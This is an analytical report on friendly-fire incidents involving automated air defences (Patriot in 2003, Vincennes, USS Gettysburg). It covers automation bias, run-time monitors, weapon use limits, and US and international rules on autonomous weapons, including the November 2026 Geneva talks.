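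The 18 per cent figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements. If the engagements were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even 2 per cent would be high for a crew that had learned not to question the system.

### The RAF Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

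The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

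The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, worked when ground staff checked it before the engines started. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight, and thought a power failure was the most likely explanation. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked that the switches were in the right positions, but he couldn't tell from this whether the equipment was replying. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it unless they knew the IFF had failed.

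All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This left the crew knowing little about other aircraft in the area, and the board thought it might also have made the codes harder to get. The Mode 1 codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

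The board wrote that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew was fully trained, but its training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on false alarms or the missiles Iraq actually had. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that there was no single cause.

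### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. Whether a battery fired then depended on two settings:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Waits for an operator's authorisation |
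| Automatic | No launch | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

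The launcher fired a PAC-3, a missile that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found an F/A-18. The missile killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

The standby arrangement made it harder to notice which mode a battery was in. While the launchers were on standby, a battery held its fire in both automatic and semi-automatic mode. The difference appeared only when someone ordered the launchers to ready. The arrangement was also at most ten days old, so nobody could have had much practice with it.

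Accounts of the soldiers' conduct differ. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, US Central Command said in a summary of its investigation that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary didn't name the procedures. Hawley says that the crews did what they had been trained to do. Both accounts can be right if the training had come to differ from the written procedures, but the summary is too short to show whether it had.

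An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

Other crews in Iraq saw false tracks. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS report that Patriot operators saw "spurious targets" that the system identified as ballistic missiles. If the same interference reached two batteries' radars, the second battery's report of a missile would add very little to the first, though a tactical director might take the two reports as good confirmation.

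#### Rules, faults and training gaps

In both shootdowns, part of the system worked exactly as its designers intended:

| Step | What kind of step it was |
|---|---|
| The computer labels the descending Tornado an anti-radiation missile | Rules as written: the Tornado met the broad criteria |
| The Tornado's IFF doesn't reply | Fault: probably a power failure, with no cockpit warning |
| The battery has no Mode 1 codes | Gap in preparation, probably made worse by missing communications equipment |
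| The crew accepts the label and fires | Rules of engagement followed, but with little training in false alarms |
| The radar system reports a missile that doesn't exist | Fault: electromagnetic interference |
| The director expects "ready" to mean only preparation | Training gap, made worse by a new arrangement |
| A launcher fires when it becomes ready | Rules as written: the battery was in automatic mode |
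| Soldiers depart from launch procedures | Disputed: Central Command's finding, without details |

Repairing the faults would probably have prevented both shootdowns, but the same rules and training would have remained when the next fault occurred. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had also performed very poorly in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The armed forces therefore knew that friendly aircraft often failed to reply, while crews were learning to trust labels that relied partly on those replies.

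### Automation bias and mode confusion

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can lead them to miss something the machine didn't report, or to act on incorrect output. Mode confusion means that an operator thinks the system is in one mode when it is in another, and so expects the wrong response.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested automation bias with students in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events that needed a response. They missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, although their instruments showed these events. Students without the aid missed about 3 per cent.

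Wrong advice can also lead people to make errors. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled several experiments on computer aids for medical decisions and found that people given wrong advice were 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision than people who had no aid (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent).

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied what happens when people get used to automation. Volunteers flew a simulation while a computer monitored the engines for malfunctions and occasionally missed one. They caught only about a third of the missed malfunctions when the computer's reliability stayed constant, but about 82 per cent when it kept rising and falling. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they did very well in either case. This suggests that they were able to monitor the computer but gave their attention to other work because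 it seemed dependable.

These experiments used students, medical staff and other volunteers who were not under fire. The percentages they found can't be applied directly to missile crews, although the direction of the effect is probably the same.

Mode confusion is harder to quantify. Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1994) had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with an automated flight management system. They traced most of the pilots' difficulties to gaps in their understanding of the modes and to losing track of which one was active. The study is good evidence that trained professionals can become confused about modes, but it does not show how often this would happen in an air-defence battalion.

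The F/A-18 shootdown fits the definition of mode confusion well if Hawley's account of the order is right. The Tornado shootdown is a less clear case of automation bias. In the experiments, people ignored correct information in front of them, but the Patriot crew had no IFF reply, little contact with other units and about a minute to decide. They accepted the computer's label, but even a sceptical crew might have found nothing to contradict it.

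### When the data were right: USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly, and the captain gave the order to fire.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data. According to the recordings, the airliner was climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. But members of the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship.

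The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a momentary reply in a military IFF mode. Investigators thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's query was still covering the airport after the airliner had left. So the equipment received a genuine reply that a crew member attributed to the wrong aircraft. Once the crew expected an F-14, some of them apparently heard or read later information in a way that fitted that expectation. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment".

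Even correct altitude data were hard to interpret on the ship's displays. The large screens showed no altitude, so operators had to compare numbers on a small readout over time to see whether an aircraft was climbing. People under fire can easily get this wrong.

The captain had a little under four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, several times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had. If his crew had trusted the altitude readings more, they might have held their fire. Unlike in the Patriot case, simply teaching operators to doubt the computer would not have helped. They needed to know which of its outputs were reliable and which needed checking.

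### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. Sailors had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing at American ships. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

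#### Equipment and crew knowledge

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation, which found several intermittent faults in the ship's IFF system. It sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies with data from other sensors. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also become unreliable. To let a helicopter land, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

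A new shift took over the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction, so they saw the jets as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

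Knowing whether the IFF works changes what a missing reply means. Suppose that, before the IFF query, an approaching object is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. If working equipment fails to identify 2 per cent of friendly jets, a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the ship's IFF is completely broken, nothing ever produces a reply. So:

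IFF works: odds of a missile = (1/10) × 50 = 5 to 1, or 83%

IFF is broken: odds of a missile = (1/10) × 1 = 1 to 10, or 9%

Both crews would see the same symbol on the screen, but the query would give the first crew fairly strong evidence of a missile and the second crew no evidence either way. The numbers are invented. The Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so its crew was somewhere between these two cases, but its operators treated the missing identification as though the equipment worked. Investigators called this an "expectation and false belief".

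#### Decisions and findings

The pilots watched the missiles turn towards them, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The ship fired its second missile only about a minute after the first, so even a quick order might have come too late to stop it. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

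Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also said that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: the cruiser Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the strike group, its crew gave too little "forceful backup," and the group lacked cohesion. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a strike group official complained that joint exercises had rushed through a list without leaving time to repeat anything that failed.

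That summary leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults, which makes the accident look more like a purely human failure than it does in the investigation. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the equipment's condition and the group's proficiency.

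The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials stressed the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat. This is probably true, but the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, so outsiders can't judge how much weight investigators gave to each cause.

### Does a human who can intervene make the system safe?

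People often defend automatic weapons by saying that a human can always step in. For this to prevent a wrong shot, the operator needs enough time, information that reveals the mistake, and enough practice to recognise it and act. Let T mean that there is enough time, I that the information is there, and A that the operator acts correctly on it. Then:

P(stops a wrong shot) = P(T) × P(I, given T) × P(A, given T and I)

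If these probabilities are 80, 60 and 70 per cent, the operator stops about 34 per cent of wrong shots. Perfect training would raise this to only 48 per cent, because training can't supply missing time or information.

#### Time

Suppose the invented battery's crew wants to hit an approaching jet while it is at least 10 km away. At 320 m/s, the jet takes 94 seconds to fly from 40 km to 10 km. A missile averaging 1,000 m/s takes 10 seconds to reach it, and the IFF query takes two more, so the crew has about 82 seconds left. That is enough time for one 30-second call to a neighbouring battery, but not for three.

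After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the decision effectively removed the Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the extra human check would have done. He accepts that automatic operation is necessary against a large missile attack, because people making each decision could be overwhelmed.

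Because such a system is tightly coupled, crews have little time to correct a mistake after launch. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but only after realising that something is wrong. Another mistake can also follow quickly, as it did with the Gettysburg's second missile.

#### Information

An operator who looks at the same track as the computer will often make the same mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a source of information that didn't depend on the radar's label or the aircraft's IFF, such as contact with air traffic controllers. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", although people tended to assume that air-defence systems routinely shared and matched their data.

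Hawley describes a related weakness in the Patriot's design. In automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence the engagement, so they could largely only accept the whole process or stop it. The launchers' standby setting added one more chance to intervene, but it gave the director no better information about the false track. A prompt telling him that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as they were ready might have prevented the launch.

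#### Practice

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate after a general wrote about the problem of staying alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at supervising a system that almost always works. They get less practice at controlling it themselves and are slower to notice trouble and take over. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if somebody is at the controls.

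The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley broadly agrees but is more pessimistic about how well people can do the job. The evidence from 2003 supports both views. More control would have helped a director who understood the mode, but it might have done little for a crew that had practised only against standard attacks.

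The Vincennes case shows that people can also introduce errors. But the four shootdowns aren't enough to conclude that people make air defences less safe, because investigators write long reports about wrong shots and rarely publish cases where an operator stopped one. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but these don't show how often human intervention works.

### Training with injected faults

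An instructor can inject a fault by adding a false track, switching off an IFF reply or changing a mode without telling the trainees. Suppose a school runs 200 drills, of which 190 contain a real missile and 10 contain a friendly jet labelled as a missile. A trainee who always presses "engage" scores 95 per cent overall, so the school has to mark the false alarms separately to see that he got all 10 wrong.

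A trainee who catches all ten false alarms in the drills could still miss about 26 per cent of such false alarms, by the same calculation as for weapon tests with no failures. That figure applies only to false alarms similar to those in the drills.

Experiments suggest that experiencing failures during training works better than hearing about them. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw it make mistakes in training, and the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen mistakes checked its later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, but not completely. The researchers concluded that such training reduces misuse of automation but may not be enough to prevent it.

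After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two Patriot shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But he says similar incidents still happened in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something they hadn't trained for. He gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so we can't tell from his account how much the new training helped.

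A school can also include too many faults in its training. If half of all missile symbols in training are false, crews may learn to hesitate, and a real missile may get through. Instructors need to measure missed attacks as well as wrong shots, and include some cases in which crews should fire immediately. They should also vary the faults, because a crew that always sees the same false track may memorise it.

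This training takes time, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had added the new material to older courses without making them much longer, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. An operator who has just learned when to doubt the system may have changed jobs by the time it next makes an error.

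## Limits on use and what governments require

Crews often lack the time or information to stop a mistaken shot, so armed forces also restrict where, when and at what a weapon may fire. These limits reduce the number of situations the weapon can encounter and the damage it can do before someone stops it.

### Damage potential

Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing autonomous system could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, he lists five things that determine it:

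- its inherent hazard, meaning how powerful it is and what it attacks,
- the time between the failure and the correction,
- how fast it can move from one target to the next,
- how much ammunition it carries, and
- how far it can reach.

He compares four weapons that home in on radars: the existing HARM missile and Harpy, and two hypothetical reusable drones. He imagines that the same software error makes each mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

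| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Freedom to search | Possible wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A person, who launches it at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes in flight, with a narrow field of view | One per launch |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours over a wide area | One per launch, but operators may be unable to recall those already in the air |
| Drone that needs approval | A person, who approves each attack | A wide area, but each missile goes only to an approved target | One, if the operator then stops approving attacks |
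| Drone that needs no approval | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours, possibly over thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles |

All four weapons could use the same seeker and program, so the differences in risk come from how much freedom each weapon has. Someone launching a HARM can consider whether the target radar is next to a school, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only the area as a whole.

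### A worked example

The invented battery can engage aircraft up to 40 km away in any direction. Suppose its commander leaves it in automatic mode for eight hours, that three friendly aircraft an hour fly within range without giving a valid reply, and that a quarter of them are approaching fast and descending. The expected number of friendly aircraft that meet the rule is:

3 × 8 × 0.25 = 6

If the aircraft arrive independently, the chance that at least one meets the rule is 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8 per cent. The commander can reduce this chance by adding limits one at a time. The table assumes that friendly traffic comes evenly from all directions and that one in 50 jets that meet the rule flies faster than 600 m/s.

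| Limits in force | Friendly aircraft expected to meet the rule | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.8% |
| Fire only into a quarter of the circle | 1.5 | 78% |
| The same, for two hours instead of eight | 0.375 | 31% |
| The same, and only at targets faster than 600 m/s | 0.0075 | 0.7% |

The speed limit still lets the battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which fly much faster than 600 m/s, but a person would have to approve shots at most enemy aircraft.

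Limiting the number of shots doesn't change any of these chances, but it reduces the possible damage. The battery holds 16 missiles, fires two at each target, and can start a new engagement every 30 seconds. Suppose 12 friendly jets return together with last week's IFF codes, and the crew takes five minutes to realise that something is wrong. The battery fires its last two missiles after three and a half minutes, in its eighth engagement, before anyone steps in. If an operator has to release the battery after each target, it can shoot down only one jet, provided the operator finds out what the first missiles hit before releasing it again. In 60 batteries with the same fault and similar traffic, the limit would reduce the greatest possible loss from 480 aircraft to 60.

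The same limit weakens the defence against a real attack. If each release takes 20 seconds, the battery can start an engagement only every 50 seconds, so in four minutes it engages five enemy missiles instead of eight. A commander who expects a mass attack may reasonably accept a higher risk to friendly aircraft, and should tighten the limits again once the danger has passed.

How reliable a limit is also depends on how the weapon enforces it. A drone that uses GPS to stay inside an area can leave it if an enemy feeds it false signals, and a program that switches a weapon off after two hours needs a correct clock. Physical limits are harder to defeat. With fuel for 20 minutes at 50 m/s, a drone can't fly more than 60 km through the air, whatever its software calculates, and a launcher loaded with two missiles can't fire a third.

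### Run-time monitors

Engineers can also enforce a limit with a run-time monitor, a simple separate program that watches a complex one and stops or replaces it when it breaks a set limit. The American computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a well-known version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Suppose a drone flying at 50 m/s must not leave a marked area. Its monitor could work like this:

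1. Engineers set the limit, which is the edge of the area.
2. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the drone's position and heading and works out how far it is from the edge.
3. If the drone still has room to turn away, the complex flight program stays in control.
4. If it is about to run out of room, the monitor switches control to a much simpler program that turns the drone around and circles until an operator takes over.

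The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the edge. In a turn banked at 30 degrees, the drone needs this much room:

turn radius = v² / (g × tan 30°) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 442 m

The drone flies another 100 m in the two seconds it takes to bank, and up to 5 m between checks. A 20 m allowance for position errors brings the total to 567 m, so the monitor should switch while the drone is still that far inside the edge.

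The flight program might have a million lines of code and faults that nobody has found. The monitor and the simple program might have a few thousand lines between them, few enough for formal verification to be practical. As long as the sensors and controls work, engineers can then know that the flight program can't take the drone out of the area, even if they can't predict everything it will do.

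US Air Force F-16s have used a similar idea since 2014, except that the system monitors the pilot's flying. It compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map and, if the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it up. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness.

#### When the monitor shares a bad sensor

A monitor gives no protection if it relies on the same wrong information as the program it watches. Suppose an enemy's false GPS signals make the drone appear to be 2 km further inside the area than it is. When the drone reaches the edge, both programs calculate that it has 2 km to spare. The monitor works correctly, but it doesn't switch until the drone is well outside the area.

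The monitor could detect some false GPS signals by comparing the GPS position with a second estimate from the drone's motion sensors. With the small acceleration error assumed earlier, 0.01 m/s², the second estimate is off by 450 m after five minutes, so a sudden disagreement of 2 km would stand out. After about ten and a half minutes, the estimate's own error reaches 2 km, and the monitor can no longer tell false signals from ordinary drift. An enemy could also shift the GPS position slowly enough to stay within the expected error.

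Monitors can also switch when they shouldn't. Something similar happened to the F-35 at Eielson, although it had no monitor of this kind. A wrong sensor reading made its computers switch to a different set of controls, and the pilot lost the aircraft. The simpler program must also be safe in the situation in which it takes over. A drone can usually circle, but a battery that stops firing during a real attack may leave the people it protects defenceless.

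In the hypothetical battery, a monitor could reliably enforce a limit of two missiles every five minutes, because it only has to count launches. If the monitor used the same radar as the battery, it would receive the same false track and couldn't reliably prevent the battery from firing at it.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on development.

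The White House set a deadline of 3 September for updating the January 2023 text, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by late November 2026, so the 2023 rules probably still apply. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still listed them as the latest version in March 2026. The White House order also requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

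The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive has never clearly defined this phrase. It is more specific about limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Engineers could use a run-time monitor to meet this requirement, though the directive doesn't specify a method. The directive doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

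#### Testing and retesting

Weapons need realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Any change to the system after the first operational tests requires suitable testing to show that critical safety features still work.

The directive pays particular attention to "operating states", each defined as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. It also refers to a table of how the system can move between these states. Each new or revised state gets its own tests at DOT&E's direction, and a change to the table may require new operational tests of the whole system. This is a sensible way to look for problems like the one with the Patriot's launchers in 2003. A battery with two modes has two possible switches between them. Adding a third mode raises this to six, so testers have to check four new switches as well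 as the new mode.

The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. The arrival of an allied squadron with different IFF codes could therefore lead to a retest of the hypothetical battery, even with unchanged software, but only if somebody noticed the squadron and recognised that it mattered.

Much of this work depends on DOT&E, which had already lost staff in 2025. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

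#### Training and displays

The armed services must certify that they have trained operators in what the weapon can do and how to use it. They must also review this training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

The display must clearly show the system's status, including which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform itself. This requirement addresses the confusion behind the F/A-18 shootdown, where a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. But examiners could still repeat the Army's mistake from before 2003 if they leave false tracks and unexpected modes out of certification.

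#### Who reviews what

Under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, generally must approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services put them into use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering | The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment |
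| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits | Doctrine, training and controls let people exercise suitable judgement |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions |
| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safety measures are in place, and someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data and use |
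| Corrections | No specific check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on testing.

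The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Aircraft normally count as equipment, even with a pilot inside. The invented battery would qualify when its crew is on duty and it is protecting a base, and a Patriot in automatic mode probably would too. Exempt weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review.

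The exemption is partly justified because such attacks leave little time and a crew in a fixed position can learn what normally flies nearby. But both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 involved a supervised defensive weapon, so senior review can still be necessary for such weapons. An army could review the automatic mode once, before sending the weapon to war, without delaying any shots.

The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It sets no maximum failure rate and leaves senior officials to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Outsiders can therefore check whether the process covers the right subjects, but not how strictly the department applies it.

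#### The Senate's proposal

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require manual fail-safes and records of the data and logic that weapons use to select targets. Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository could record cases in which operators stopped a mistaken shot, which armed forces rarely publish. The bill's future was uncertain when Liang wrote, and the House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

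### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't ratified it, but its own rules require legal reviews, and its directive on autonomous weapons extends them to modifications of those weapons.

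Reviewers need to know how a weapon will behave because the law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users can't direct at a specific military target or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. Suppose lawyers review the invented battery. Airliners cruise at about 250 m/s, so they would normally stay below the 300 m/s threshold. But with a tailwind of 60 m/s, an airliner approaches at 310 m/s. If it has just begun to descend and comes within 40 km, it meets every condition of the rule, including the lack of a valid friendly reply, because it has no military IFF equipment.

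The lawyers might approve the battery on condition that crews use automatic mode only in areas closed to airliners. But they could set this limit only if an engineer had thought of the tailwind or a tester had tried it, so the legal review can be no better than the technical evidence the lawyers receive.

These legal rules mainly protect civilians and others not taking part in the fighting. They don't generally prohibit an army from accidentally shooting down its own aircraft. A weapon could therefore pass a legal review and still have the fault that led a Patriot to fire at the RAF Tornado, so armed forces need separate safety reviews.

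Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings. The time allowed for a review also varies. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so these details may have changed.

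Ten days may be enough for lawyers to assess completed tests, but it leaves almost no time to order new ones. The ban on repeat reviews avoids duplicated work, but it could leave new risks unreviewed if "material change" covers only the equipment. For example, a new helicopter route next to a counter-drone gun can create a risk without any change to the gun.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that goes beyond national reviews. According to Anews, the organization called in November 2026 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on all others. In setting out this position in 2021, the Red Cross described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The restrictions it suggested for other autonomous weapons included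 limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and the scale of their use.

An Associated Press report carried by the Florida television station WFTV explains the Red Cross's concern by contrasting autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory. The person who fires a gun chooses where to point it, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will attack, or when and where. This is true even if the weapon follows simple written rules, because its targets depend on what it encounters.

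The ban would be hard to apply to the invented battery because the battery's predictability depends partly on how people use it. In the worked example, when it ran for eight hours and covered every direction, it was almost certain to meet a friendly aircraft that satisfied its rule. With all the limits in force, the chance fell below 1 per cent. A treaty that classified weapons only by their design would treat both uses alike. The Red Cross's restrictions on time, area and targets deal with this problem better than the ban.

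#### Is existing law enough?

Some governments consider existing humanitarian law adequate. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever technology they use. A commander who releases a weapon over a town without being able to limit whom it attacks already breaks the law. Supporters of this view can also argue that a new treaty might become outdated or ban defensive systems that save lives.

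The law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's behaviour before activating it. One state may let its crews leave a weapon in automatic mode near an air route for eight hours, while another limits its crews to 30 minutes. Since states can keep their legal reviews secret, other states may never discover the difference. Existing law deals well with clear cases, so a common standard would help most with weapons that usually work but whose failures nobody can confidently rule out.

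#### What predictability leaves out

A rule about predictability may fail to prevent the worst outcomes because some of the most harmful uses of weapons are predictable. A weapon that reliably attacks every person in a village does what its user expects, and a group that wanted to kill civilians would have little use for an unpredictable one. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before the Geneva conference that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people.

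A weapon can also cause a disaster by correctly attacking a military target. Scharre gives the example of an autonomous drone that destroys an enemy radar while on patrol during a crisis. The drone may have identified the right target, but the strike could start a war its commanders did not intend.

The scale of a failure matters as well. Suppose weapon A wrongly attacks one target in 1 per cent of its uses. Weapon B fails in only 0.001 per cent of its uses, but then it wrongly attacks 5,000 targets:

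A: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 wrong attacks per use

B: 0.00001 × 5,000 = 0.05 wrong attacks per use

Weapon B behaves as expected far more often, but it causes five times as much harm on average, and a single failure can be catastrophic. A government that looked only at the failure rate would still prefer Weapon B.

These objections are convincing against a treaty that deals only with predictability. They are weaker against the full Red Cross proposal, which would also ban weapons that target people and limit the scale of use. Predictability still matters, because commanders need it to keep even a well-intentioned attack within legal limits.

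### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

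The states instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028, the experts are due to recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the states agreed to develop a text but avoided the question that divided them most.

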